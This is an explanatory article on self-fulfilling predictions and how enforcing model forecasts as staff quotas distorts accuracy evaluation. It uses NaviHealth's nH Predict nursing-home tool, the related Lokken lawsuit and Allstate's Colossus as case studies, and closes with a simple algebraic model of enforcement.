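# When Model Forecasts Become Staff Quotas: Self-Fulfilling Predictions and How to Evaluate Them

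## Forecasts, targets and predictions that make themselves true

A prediction about people can change what they do, and so change whether it comes true. Economists and sociologists have studied this effect for about a century, and machine-learning researchers began studying it around 2020. It becomes a practical problem when an institution uses a model to forecast an outcome that its own staff can influence, then judges the staff by how closely the outcome matches the forecast. If staff respond by steering the outcome toward the forecast, the model will look accurate even if the forecast would otherwise have been wrong.

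In an invented case, a woman of 82 enters a nursing home to recover from a broken hip. From her age, diagnosis and mobility, a model forecasts a stay of 15 days, but she needs 20. On day 15 she still cannot get from her bed to the bathroom alone, and staff using their own judgement would keep her until she can. However, the manager scores staff on how often patients leave within a day of the forecast, so they discharge her on day 15. The model's error for this patient, computed from the home's data, is therefore zero.

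The *forecast* is the model's statement of what will happen in her case, a stay of 15 days. The manager has turned it into a *quota*, which is a forecast, or a band around one, that staff are rewarded for meeting or penalized for missing. Here the band is 14 to 16 days. The *recorded outcome* is the stay shown in the home's data, 15 days, which an evaluator will normally treat as the "ground truth" when scoring the model. The *outcome without the forecast* is what would have happened in her case if nobody had seen or acted on the forecast, a stay of 20 days.

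Without the forecast, this woman would have stayed as long as she needed, but the stay that happens without a forecast isn't always the stay a person needs. A home that is paid by the day might keep people too long even without a forecast, and a purely predictive model should still forecast that longer stay.

A prediction is *self-fulfilling* when its use moves the outcome toward it, and *self-negating* when its use moves the outcome away. Suppose the model forecasts 40 days for a second patient, correctly, and an alarmed therapist adds daily sessions that get him home on day 28. Add a third patient who was always going to be ready on day 15, and the home has these cases:

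| Patient | Forecast | Outcome without the forecast | Recorded outcome | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent home early to meet the quota | 15 | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Ready to leave on day 15 anyway | 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Given extra therapy because of the forecast | 40 | 40 | 28 | 12 |

The first two patients look identical in the data, although the model was five days wrong about one of them. The model was exactly right about the third but appears to have missed by 12 days. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, makes the general point that events may confirm a false prediction if expectations are self-fulfilling, and falsify a correct one if they are self-defeating. An evaluator needs to know what would have happened without the forecast, and the home's data do not include that.

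*Performativity* is the umbrella term for the causal influence of a prediction on the outcome it predicts. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, write it as a function p\*(x, ŷ), which gives the probability of the outcome based on a case's features x and the prediction ŷ it receives. A setting is performative if changing only the prediction for a given case changes this probability. Their examples include a firm that goes bankrupt because a lender predicted insolvency and refused the loan, and a patient who dies after a prediction of death led doctors to choose palliative over curative care.

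Forecasts are often meant to be performative, that is, to change the outcomes they predict. Some American school districts predict which pupils will fail to graduate so that they can help them. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Social Prediction* page points out that such a system should make self-negating predictions if it works. When a pupil it flagged graduates because of that help, the prediction counts as an error.

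### Discrimination and calibration

Many models give a probability instead of a number of days. Evaluators usually ask two questions about such a model, and the answers can differ.

*Discrimination* is how well the model ranks cases. The usual measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a random case with the outcome scores above a random case without it, counting ties as half. Suppose a model predicts whether patients will stay more than 20 days. It gives four patients probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the patients at 0.9 and 0.4 stay that long. Pairing each long-stay patient with each short-stay patient gives four pairs. The patient at 0.9 ranks above both short-stay patients, while the patient at 0.4 ranks above only the one at 0.2. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5 on average.

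*Calibration* is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If the model gives 100 patients a 30% chance of a long stay, about 30 of them should have one. If 45 do, the model's predictions are 15 percentage points too low for that group, however well it ranks the patients. Halving every predicted probability makes a well-calibrated model poorly calibrated but doesn't change its AUC, because the order stays the same. If every patient is given the home's average rate, predictions and frequencies agree, but the AUC drops to 0.5 because every pair is a tie.

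Both measures are calculated from the recorded outcomes, regardless of what caused them. If staff in the four-patient example treat any probability above 0.5 as an instruction to keep the patient, they keep the 0.6 patient for three weeks and send the 0.4 patient home early. All four pairs are then in order and the AUC is 1, although the model and its four probabilities haven't changed.

### From Morgenstern to the fixed point

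Early writers on this subject worried about the opposite problem, forecasts that defeat themselves. Oskar Morgenstern, an Austrian economist who later wrote the founding book of game theory with John von Neumann, wrote a critique of business forecasting during a stay at Harvard in the 1920s and published it in Austria in 1928. Friedman (2014), in *Fortune Tellers*, quotes its central claim, that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure." Morgenstern used the example of Sherlock Holmes fleeing Professor Moriarty. Each man tries to guess what the other will do, knowing that the other is guessing too, so the guessing never ends. The problem would be worse in an economy, which has far more than two parties.

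*Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and the Creation of Game Theory* (Leonard, 2010) lists other objections Morgenstern raised, including that economic samples were too small and too varied for statistical induction, and adds that he contradicted himself. His argument about reactions is the one that lasted. Unlike an astronomer's prediction, which doesn't affect the stars, an economist's forecast creates expectations among consumers, who falsify it by acting on them.

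That argument shows that a public forecast can change the outcome, but not that the outcome must move away from the forecast. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) described a case where it moves toward the forecast. In his parable, the Last National Bank is solvent in 1932 when a rumour of insolvency starts. Depositors who believe the rumour withdraw their money, and the growing queues persuade others to do the same. By the end of the following day the bank has failed, and the false rumour has become true. Merton called the result a "reign of error", because "the prophet will cite the actual course of events as proof" of having been right all along. He mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote.

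Merton's main concern was racial prejudice, and his example there comes closer to a test. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, saying they were strikebreakers. Shut out of the unions and many other jobs, thousands of Black workers had little choice but to work for employers whose staff were on strike, and the unionists took this as proof. Merton wrote that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared in industries where unions had since admitted Black workers. He was in effect checking what happened where nobody was acting on the prediction. That is the right comparison to look for, although this one is loose because those industries may have differed in other ways.

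Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, later made the counterfactual part of the definition: a different belief would have produced a different outcome. He also added a second condition, that at least some of the people involved mistake the causal order and think the belief merely reflected the facts. By his definition, British drivers who keep to the left are not fulfilling a prophecy, because they know why everyone does it. An enforced forecast does not clearly meet this second condition. The nurse who discharged the woman with the broken hip knows why she left on day 15, but a director who sees only the monthly accuracy figure may not. The second condition matters less than the first for judging a model, because enforcement inflates the accuracy figure even if everyone involved understands how.

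Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) replied formally to Morgenstern in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon did so separately the same year, writing about election polls. They distinguished a private prediction, which changes nothing because nobody hears it, from a public one, and asked whether a public prediction could alter events and still come true.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give the argument in one dimension. Scale the outcome y so that it lies between 0 and 1, and let R be the response function, which gives the outcome that follows when the forecast is ŷ:

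y = R(ŷ)

A public forecast ŷ comes true if it equals R(ŷ), the outcome it causes. Such a value is a *fixed point* of R, and at least one exists if R is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps. To see why, consider the gap R(ŷ) − ŷ. At ŷ = 0 the gap is R(0), which cannot be negative, and at ŷ = 1 it is R(1) − 1, which cannot be positive. Because the gap is also continuous, it must equal zero somewhere from 0 to 1. Graphically, an unbroken line drawn inside a square from the left side to the right side must touch the diagonal. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to several variables.

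An election with an underdog effect, where some voters turn against whoever is ahead, illustrates the argument. Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a poll, and that after a published forecast ŷ her share is R(ŷ) = 0.78 − 0.5ŷ. If a pollster publishes 60%, which would have been correct if unpublished, she wins only 48%. If the pollster publishes 52%, her share is 0.78 − 0.26 = 0.52, and the forecast is correct. So Morgenstern was wrong to think that the reaction to a forecast must falsify it.

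In economics, John Muth built on the result in his 1961 work on rational expectations. But the result establishes only that a correct public forecast exists and doesn't provide a way to find it. As Palacio-Vera points out, to find it the forecaster would have to know R, including how far people will believe the announcement, and may never learn it.

The theorem's continuity requirement is also a real restriction. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) notes that some critics think it so unrealistic for social life that the theorem rarely applies. Institutions often act on thresholds. Suppose a school helps every pupil whose forecast risk of dropping out is 50% or more, and help cuts a pupil's risk from 80% to 20%. No forecast can be right for that pupil, because any forecast below 50% means no help and a risk of 80%, while any forecast of 50% or more brings help and a risk of 20%.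 *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found a related failure in a model of trade under uncertainty. Even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

There can also be several fixed points. In Merton's bank, a forecast that nobody will withdraw comes true if people believe it, and so does a forecast that everybody will. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) notes that if a forecaster keeps adjusting the forecast to match the last outcome, the fixed point it settles on can depend on accidents such as where it started. A forecast that satisfies y = R(y) is correct whether or not it benefits anyone, so the forecast that ruins the bank is as correct as the one that keeps it open.

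In the extreme case of full enforcement, staff always discharge patients on exactly the forecast day. Then R(ŷ) = ŷ for every forecast they can meet, so each of those forecasts is a fixed point and the response curve lies along the diagonal. A forecast of 12 days for the woman with the broken hip would have come true, and so would a forecast of 30. Neither match would give the home, or a later model trained on its records, any information about her recovery.

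### Why Goodhart's and Campbell's laws are not enough

Self-fulfilling forecasts may look like another case of gamed targets. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" when someone relies on it to control something (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). He was writing about monetary policy. Central banks adopted certain monetary measures as targets because they had moved with inflation, and in most cases the relationship then broke down (*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI*, 2020). Marilyn Strathern gave the popular version in 1997: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (FORRT, *Goodhart's Law*).

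The psychologist Donald Campbell wrote in a paper that dates from 1976 that the more decision-makers rely on a social indicator, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor (Campbell, 2011). This is now known as Campbell's law. One of his examples is the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police force solves. Officers under pressure to raise it corrupted the figure by leaving complaints unrecorded until they had solved them. They also corrupted justice itself by arranging lighter sentences for burglars who confessed to many old crimes, including some they had probably not committed. In Texarkana, private contractors who were paid according to pupils' gains in test scores taught them the answers to items on the final test.

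Both laws partly apply to the nursing home, since length of stay is a less reliable sign of recovery under the quota than it was before. But the laws describe a measure that stops tracking its goal once it becomes a target, and here the target is the model's own forecast. The manager scores staff on the gap between the forecast and the recorded outcome, which is also the model's error. Anything staff do to improve their score, honest or not, therefore improves the model's accuracy by the same amount.

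The effect can also occur without anyone gaming the forecast. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, reject the idea that their field merely repackages Goodhart's law. They give the example of drivers who all take the route forecast to be fastest and so jam it, without meaning to manipulate the forecast. A nurse who sincerely trusts the model and plans each discharge around it will also raise its accuracy.

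In practice, Goodhart's case and an enforced forecast differ in their warning signs. The regularity Goodhart described collapsed under pressure, and economists could see the collapse in their data. Enforcing a forecast makes recorded outcomes match it more closely, but it also makes the match weaker evidence of the model's ability to predict. Routine accuracy reports don't measure that second effect.

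## Tracing how a forecast comes to bind staff: Medicare nursing-home stays

The nursing home in the invented example had one manager and one rule, so the route from forecast to discharge was obvious. In a real institution the forecast may pass through several departments or companies, and some of the people who act on it may never meet the patient. Before calculating any accuracy figure, an evaluator should trace that route with five questions:

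1. Who sees the forecast?
2. What date or action does it trigger?
3. Whom does the institution score on matching it?
4. Who may override it, and at what cost to themselves?
5. Who creates the recorded outcome?

If nobody sees a forecast and it triggers nothing, it cannot have changed the outcome, so an evaluator can interpret its accuracy figures as usual. A forecast that staff see but can freely ignore might change the outcome somewhat. It becomes a quota when staff are scored against it and overriding it is burdensome. The last question matters because the size of the model's error can depend on what the institution counts as the outcome.

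The questions are harder to answer for a real tool, such as nH Predict, which the American company NaviHealth uses to forecast how long older patients will stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. The evidence about it comes in four kinds. *Documents* are records made in the course of the work, such as training manuals and medical notes. *Testimony* is what people with direct knowledge have told reporters, investigators or a court, including the company's own statements. *Allegations* are claims that a party to a lawsuit has yet to prove. *Findings* are conclusions that a judge or official inquiry reached after examining evidence. Documents and findings usually deserve the most weight, but a document may describe a policy that managers never enforced, and the judge or inquiry behind a finding may have considered a narrower question than the evaluator's.

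### How nH Predict produces a discharge date

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over. More than half of those eligible now get it through Medicare Advantage, in which a private insurer receives a set payment for each member to cover their care, so the insurer saves money on every nursing-home day it does not pay for. Many of these insurers hire NaviHealth to manage care after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest of these insurers, UnitedHealthcare, bought NaviHealth in May 2020 in a deal worth $2.5 billion.

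Most of what the public knows about the tool comes from Ross and Herman (2023), who investigated it for the health news outlet STAT using internal documents, court records and interviews with former employees. NaviHealth's care coordinators, who are mostly nurses and therapists, enter a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities, such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon and how much help the patient needs to reach the toilet. The tool then finds similar patients in a database of about 6 million past patients, estimates the length of stay and gives a target discharge date. It also estimates how much therapy the patient will need and what help they will need at home.

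NaviHealth told the reporters that it had built the database over many years from reports by nursing homes and other providers, but it would not say exactly which patients were included. It has published no study of the tool's accuracy in practice.

Experts the reporters consulted pointed out that the forecast rests on an average. This is a problem for anyone who treats it as a deadline. Suppose half of the similar patients left on day 10 and half on day 24. A forecast of 17 days would be correct as an average, but none of them left on day 17, and half needed another week.

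### From forecast to payment deadline

Frances Walter, an 85-year-old from Wisconsin, entered a nursing home in 2019 with a shattered shoulder. According to Ross and Herman, nH Predict forecast that she would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. On day 17 her insurer, Security Health Plan, a NaviHealth customer, stopped paying. Medical notes from that June show that her pain was at the top of the scale and that she could not dress, use the bathroom or push a walker without help. More than a year later a federal judge called the decision to stop paying "at best, speculative" and ruled that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of further treatment.

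The evidence in Walter's case includes the forecast, the notes, and a judge's ruling. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, separately supports the dates. It describes a NaviHealth document that projects a 16.6-day stay for a patient admitted on June 3, 2019, apparently the same case, and adds that the denial came on day 17, according to the patient's lawyer. The judge decided only whether Walter still qualified for care, so the ruling shows that the forecast was too short for her but not how often the tool was wrong.

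Her records also show that the forecast reached someone with the power to act on it. Two days before the denial, a NaviHealth medical director, a physician who decides on coverage, cited the 16.6-day estimate while arguing that she had recovered enough for her coverage to end. Whether patients see the forecast is disputed. NaviHealth says it routinely shares the tool's conclusions with doctors and patients. Christine Huberty, a Wisconsin lawyer who represents Medicare patients for free, told the reporters that her clients never receive the report and that she often finds it only after filing a complaint.

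The date triggered the end of payment. An insurer cannot discharge anyone, so Walter was able to stay by spending her savings and then enrolling in Medicaid, the public programme for people with little money. Her length of stay could therefore be counted as either the days her insurer covered or the days she spent in the building.

The choice between covered days and days in the building as the outcome can decide whether the model looks accurate. Ross and Herman also describe Dolores Millam, who entered a nursing home on August 3, 2020 with a broken leg and orders to keep her weight off it for at least six weeks. The tool forecast a stay of 15 days. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying a couple of days after those 15 days had passed, but she stayed until late October, and her bill came to almost $40,000. In November a judge ordered the insurer to pay it in full. If the outcome is covered days,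 the tool's error was about two days at the end of August and more than two months by the end of November, although nothing about the patient or the forecast had changed. If the outcome is days in the building, the error was more than two months regardless of the ruling.

Millam's family kept her there and hoped to win the appeal. A patient who can't pay or borrow leaves when the insurer stops paying, so both measures match the forecast. The model's mistakes are therefore easiest to see among patients who had money, a lawyer, or relatives willing to take on debt.

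### The 1% goal

Walter's case dates from before UnitedHealth owned NaviHealth, and nobody has shown that NaviHealth was scoring coordinators on the forecast at that time. The strongest evidence that the forecast became a quota comes from later internal records that Ross and Herman obtained. The records show that NaviHealth set coordinators a goal for 2022 of keeping nursing-home stays within 3% of the days the tool forecast, then narrowed it to less than 1% for 2023. One document listed the goal among a coordinator's performance goals, and a presentation to a larger group of employees tracked their results against it each month.

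NaviHealth applied the goal to a coordinator's patients as a group. If the tool's forecasts for ten patients added up to 100 days, their actual stays could total no more than 101 days. This rule is looser than the one in the invented nursing home, where each patient had to leave within a day of the forecast, and it would distort accuracy figures differently.

Suppose the tool forecasts 10 days for each of ten patients. Without intervention, five would stay 6 days and five would stay 16, for a total of 110 days. To meet the goal, the coordinator must cut a total of nine days from the longer stays, which then average 14.2 days. The total falls to 101 days, so the forecasts look only 1% too low overall. The typical forecast is still wrong by about four days, but the overestimates for short stays nearly cancel the underestimates for long ones. An evaluator who checks only the average difference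 between forecast and outcome would therefore think the tool nearly perfect. Averaging the size of the errors, regardless of direction, would reveal the four-day error.

The 2023 goal also counted "short stays", in which a patient soon went back to hospital or chose to recover at home. A patient with a 15-day forecast who returns to hospital on day 3 leaves the coordinator 12 days to use on other patients, so a coordinator could meet the goal partly because some patients had got worse.

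Three former coordinators described pressure to match the tool's dates. One of them, an occupational therapist named Amber Lynch, told the reporters that her managers held her first to the 3% figure and then to 1%. NaviHealth fired her in the spring of 2023. She said she was fired for missing performance goals, including the one for length of stay, and for filing paperwork late, so her dismissal cannot be attributed to the forecast alone. Of the other two, who remained anonymous, one said of the forecast after the takeover, "you'd better make it happen or there's consequences".

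NaviHealth disputes this picture. Its spokesperson said that the 1% figure came from company-wide data and was one of several performance measures. The spokesperson also said that supervisors would look more closely at the reasons if coordinators missed it, but would not apply it to an individual patient's care or judge an employee on it alone. Even by that account, missing the goal brings closer attention from a supervisor. The presentation shows that the coordinators it covered met the goal early in 2023 but drifted above it by the summer, so enforcement may not have been complete.

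### What it costs to disagree

NaviHealth formally allowed coordinators to recommend that a patient stay longer than forecast. But in internal messages from 2021 that Ross and Herman read, employees complained that physician reviewers were overruling such recommendations, even for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". Former employees said managers pushed back on attempts to extend care beyond the forecast date, and that anyone who tried repeatedly might face questions about whether they needed retraining. The company said it was unaware of these complaints and that it trains its physicians to read every document in a case.

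Some disputes about when a stay should end had little to do with the forecast. Lynch recalled a 78-year-old man recovering from knee surgery who still could not manage the stairs at home when his forecast date arrived. Her manager told her to ask whether the nursing home had taught him to go up and down on his bottom. But Lynch also said Medicare's rules did not seem to support a longer stay for him. If so, the insurer might have stopped paying on about the same date without any forecast. Several former employees thought the tool was useful for understanding what a patient would need and objected only to how managers applied it.

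Patients can also override the date by appealing to an outside contractor. A former coordinator said that when patients won, a supervisor had her request updated medical records at once so that the company could begin another review. Michelle Freed, whose mother was in a California nursing home, described a weekly cycle in which the home appealed a denial and won, and then another denial followed. NaviHealth said that repeated denials can have ordinary causes, such as the arrival of a wheelchair ramp that removes the last obstacle to going home. According to Lynch, managers also counted appeals against individual coordinators. If that is right, coordinators had a reason to discourage appeals, the only way to correct the date that did not depend on their employer.

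### UnitedHealth's answer

UnitedHealth gave its fullest public answer in a February 2026 court filing, *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses*. The filing relies on sworn statements, which come from an interested party but carry legal consequences if false.

The company says that only medical directors, all of them licensed physicians, can deny coverage, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators can approve care, but if they cannot determine that it is medically necessary, they pass the case to a medical director. New medical directors train for eight to twelve weeks, partly on applying Medicare's criteria. The company says the tool helps everyone plan. If a coordinator knows roughly when a patient will go home, there is time to arrange home care, order safety equipment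 or find somewhere else for the patient to live. In an earlier statement to Ross and Herman, the company denied that NaviHealth uses the tool, or encourages employees to use it, to deny care.

In Walter's records, a medical director cited the forecast, which casts doubt on the claim that physicians do not rely on it. But a physician can cite a number without relying on it, and this was one case from 2019 involving another company's insurance plan.

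UnitedHealth's answer is compatible with the 1% goal. According to UnitedHealth Group, NaviHealth has about 1,500 coordinators working on continued stays and about 122 medical directors. These physicians see the cases that coordinators send them. A goal tied to the forecast would give coordinators a reason to send a case around the forecast date, and the physician could then decide it honestly without ever looking at the forecast. An evaluator who asks only who makes the final decision would miss this influence.

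### How a review date alone can move the outcome

The company acknowledges one such route in the filing, where it says coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient still needs care. It adds that each coordinator makes the final choice of dates using clinical judgement. Ross and Herman report that NaviHealth directed coordinators to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the exact date forecast.

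To see how much the review date can affect when coverage ends, suppose that reviewers are always right, nobody has a quota, and coverage ends only at a review. The first review falls on the forecast date, and others follow every three days. Four patients stop qualifying for care on days 11, 14, 17 and 22. The table shows when each patient's coverage ends if the tool forecasts 15 days for all of them, and if it forecasts 20.

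| Day the patient stops qualifying | Coverage ends if the forecast is 15 | Coverage ends if the forecast is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 15 | 20 |
| 14 | 15 | 20 |
| 17 | 18 | 20 |
| 22 | 24 | 23 |
| **Average error against the day in the first column** | **3.5 days** | **5 days** |
| **Average error against the recorded end of coverage** | **3 days** | **0.75 days** |

The 20-day forecast is worse because it is further, on average, from the day when patients stop qualifying. In the recorded data it looks four times as accurate, because using it delays the first review until three of the four patients are certain to fail it. This happens even though nobody is under pressure and every decision is correct. In real nursing homes, some patients leave before any review, and the home's own staff also decide when someone is ready to leave.

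The same mechanism can shorten stays for borderline patients. Medicare's criteria leave room for judgement, so two careful physicians may disagree about whether someone still needs daily skilled care. Suppose physicians end coverage for 30% of borderline patients at their first review, which falls on the forecast date, whatever that date is. Moving the forecast from day 20 to day 15 would then end coverage for those patients five days earlier.

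Planning around a forecast can also help make it come true, and this is often welcome. Someone who is well enough to go home on day 15 may wait until day 19 for a shower seat or a home-care visit. If the coordinator arranges these in advance because the forecast is 15 days, the patient leaves on day 15. According to Ross and Herman, NaviHealth's training materials instructed coordinators to bring up the tentative discharge date on their first visit and to discuss it again one or two days before a denial. By the second discussion, the family and the nursing home have had time to plan around the date.

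An evaluator with access to the records could start by comparing review dates with forecast dates. If they usually match, including for patients whose condition changed after the forecast, the tool is setting the schedule in practice, even if coordinators can choose another day.

### Who creates the recorded outcome

The patient, the family, the nursing home, the coordinator, the medical director and sometimes a judge all help determine how long a stay lasts. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at the University of California, Berkeley who studies algorithmic bias, told Ross and Herman that length of stay "is not some biological variable". It also depends on whether the patient has family to help, an accessible home and enough money to pay for more care.

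The database would reflect these influences even if NaviHealth had never made a forecast. Stays that NaviHealth itself managed pose a greater problem. Its spokesperson said the database includes other Medicare Advantage members, so it may contain stays that earlier forecasts helped to end. The company has not disclosed whether it does, or whether it records such stays by covered days or by days spent in the nursing home. An evaluator needs to know both to interpret any accuracy figure from that data.

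### What the Senate's denial rates measure

The most widely quoted numbers about this case come from the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, whose majority staff examined more than 280,000 pages of documents from three insurers. It found that UnitedHealthcare initially denied 10.9% of prior-authorization requests for post-acute care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Post-acute care is the care that follows a hospital stay, and prior authorization is the insurer's agreement to cover a service before the patient receives it. These figures are based on the company's own data and show that it became much harder to get such care approved. They do not measure the effect of holding staff to the forecast.

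The prior-authorization requests were for admission, so a denial kept a patient from entering the facility, while the length-of-stay goal applied to patients already inside. The goals the reporters found also date from 2022 and 2023, after much of the rise had happened.

The combined rate covers three kinds of facility as well, and nursing homes account for less than half of the denials:

| Type of facility | Requests in 2022 | Initially denied in 2020 | Initially denied in 2022 |
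|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility (nursing home) | 272,687 | 4.1% | 12.6% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 46,395 | 41.8% | 71.4% |
| Long-term acute care hospital | 8,393 | 50.9% | 83.7% |
| All three | 327,475 | 10.9% | 22.7% |

Multiplying requests by denial rates gives about 74,500 denials in 2022, the total behind the 22.7% figure. Of these, 54% involved the rehabilitation facilities and long-term hospitals, for which UnitedHealth Group says NaviHealth does not use nH Predict.

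The rate for nursing homes alone did rise, from 1.4% in 2019 to 12.6% in 2022, and the tool may have contributed. A NaviHealth presentation from January 2022 described a coordinator using nH Predict to determine the best placement while the patient was still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the presentation was wrong if it implied that the tool decided admissions. The company later said that coordinators have not used the tool in any part of prior-authorization reviews since May 2023, which suggests that they used it in some way before then. But any such effect would be on admissions, and it would not be evidence about a goal for length of stay.

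There is also no clean before-and-after comparison. UnitedHealthcare was testing other automated tools in 2021, and one of them increased denials in a trial. The company said the tool had found evidence the original reviewers had missed. The date of the change is also uncertain. The subcommittee treats 2022 as the first full year in which NaviHealth managed nursing-home care for UnitedHealthcare, but UnitedHealth Group says NaviHealth began some of this work in July 2019.

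Rising denials would also complicate any later study of length of stay, because a patient who never enters a nursing home has no stay to record. If the insurer turns away people with milder needs, those admitted will need longer stays on average, which could hide a real effect of the goal. To measure that effect, an evaluator would need forecasts, review dates and actual stays for patients admitted before and after the goal was introduced, and a way to adjust for changes in who was admitted. The subcommittee did not publish such data.

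### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Some of the missing evidence may emerge from *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a lawsuit that patients and their families filed in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. The plaintiffs want to represent everyone whose UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plan denied them benefits because of nH Predict.

*Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (Estate of Gene B. Lokken, 2026) alleges that the company evaluates coordinators directly on how closely they follow the tool's output, and disciplines or dismisses those who deviate. If the plaintiffs can prove this, that would answer the questions about scoring and overrides. The motion also cites the Senate figures as denials of "continued" care, although the subcommittee counted requests for admission. It also points out that patients who appeal usually win,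 but this is evidence only about appealed denials.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. He allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and for breach of the duty of good faith implied in every contract. UnitedHealthcare promised in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions about care, and the main question is whether the company kept that promise. The plaintiffs could therefore win without proof of how accurate nH Predict is, and they could lose even if the tool strongly influenced review dates, provided that physicians made the decisions.

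The most useful ruling for an evaluator so far is the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March. It requires UnitedHealth to hand over records, going back to November 2017, of how it has evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about post-acute care. UnitedHealth had argued that coordinators' performance goals were irrelevant because coordinators cannot deny coverage, but the court called documents about coordinators "directly relevant". The period covered starts well before UnitedHealthcare began using NaviHealth, so the plaintiffs may be able to see whether incentives changed. The court also ordered the company to produce documents about how the tool works and what its developers hoped to achieve, but not its source code or underlying data.

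Those records should help show whether managers enforced the forecast. Without the underlying data, though, they will not show how accurate the forecast would have been if nobody had enforced it. The court's order also left the central dispute, whether NaviHealth used the tool to make coverage decisions, for later in the case.

As of December 2026, the claim that UnitedHealth let the tool replace physicians' judgement remains an allegation. When social media posts presented the lawsuit as breaking news in September 2026, Potter (2026) replied in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that it was nearly three years old, had survived a major challenge and had forced the company to turn over internal information. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until December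 31, 2026 to ask to represent the whole group, and allows both sides to continue gathering evidence until March 2027. The case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

### Colossus: a value that the insurer can also pay

Similar questions arise about Colossus, a program that Allstate and other insurers have used to estimate what an injury claim is worth. An adjuster enters the injury and treatment, receives a suggested range and negotiates with the claimant. The insurer has even more control over the recorded outcome here, because the outcome is the amount it agrees to pay.

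In 2010 Allstate agreed to pay $10 million to settle an examination by state insurance regulators of its use of the program. Two years later the Consumer Federation of America argued in a report, *Low Ball*, that insurers could adjust, or "tune", such programs to produce lower values. Evidence of tuning does not by itself establish that Allstate held adjusters to the program's values, because an insurer could tune the program and still let adjusters pay more whenever they saw good reason. To establish that, an evaluator would need the criteria on which managers judged adjusters and records of what happened to those who settled above the range.

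The combination would be hard to detect from the insurer's own data. If managers set every value 20% too low and adjusters never exceeded those values, claimants who settled would receive 20% less, and the settlements would match the program's estimates perfectly. Jury awards would offer a partial check, because an insurer cannot hold a jury to its estimate. But few claims reach a jury, and those that do are often those where the two sides disagreed most about value.

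## Calculating what an enforced forecast does to accuracy and to the next model

A little algebra shows how much enforcement flatters a forecast. Let *n* be the number of days a patient would stay without the forecast. The letter stands for need, on the simplifying assumption that without a forecast the home would keep each patient exactly as long as necessary. Let *f* be the forecast and *y* the recorded stay. The enforcement strength, λ (lambda), is the share of the gap between n and f that staff close. It is 0 if staff ignore the forecast and 1 if every patient leaves on the forecast day. The recorded stay therefore lies a fraction λ of the way from n to f:

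y = (1 − λ)n + λf

Subtracting f from both sides gives the recorded error:

y − f = (1 − λ)(n − f)

Enforcement thus multiplies the forecast's real error, n − f, by 1 − λ. The woman with the broken hip needed 20 days and had a forecast of 15, so the real error was 5 days. The recorded error depends on how hard the manager pushes:

| Enforcement strength (λ) | Recorded stay | Recorded error |
|---|---|---|
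| 0 | 20 days | 5 days |
| 0.5 | 17.5 days | 2.5 days |
| 0.9 | 15.5 days | 0.5 days |
| 1 | 15 days | 0 days |

If λ is the same for every patient, the home's average error is multiplied by 1 − λ. The average squared error is multiplied by (1 − λ)², so at λ = 0.9 it falls by 99%. In a real home λ would vary, because staff can hurry some patients more easily than others. The remaining errors would then come mostly from patients whom staff could not hurry.

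Strong enforcement makes even random forecasts look accurate. Suppose the home gives each patient a forecast drawn at random from its past stays. Without enforcement, the correlation between forecasts and recorded stays is 0 on average. With enforcement, it is λ/√(λ² + (1 − λ)²), which is 0.71 at λ = 0.5 and 0.99 at λ = 0.9.

Enforcement can also lead a home to reject a better model. Suppose the home tests a rival model on its old records, and the rival correctly forecasts 20 days for the woman with the broken hip. Because staff were enforcing the old model's forecast, her recorded stay at λ = 0.9 is 15.5 days. The old model's error is therefore half a day, and the rival's is 4.5 days, nine times as large.

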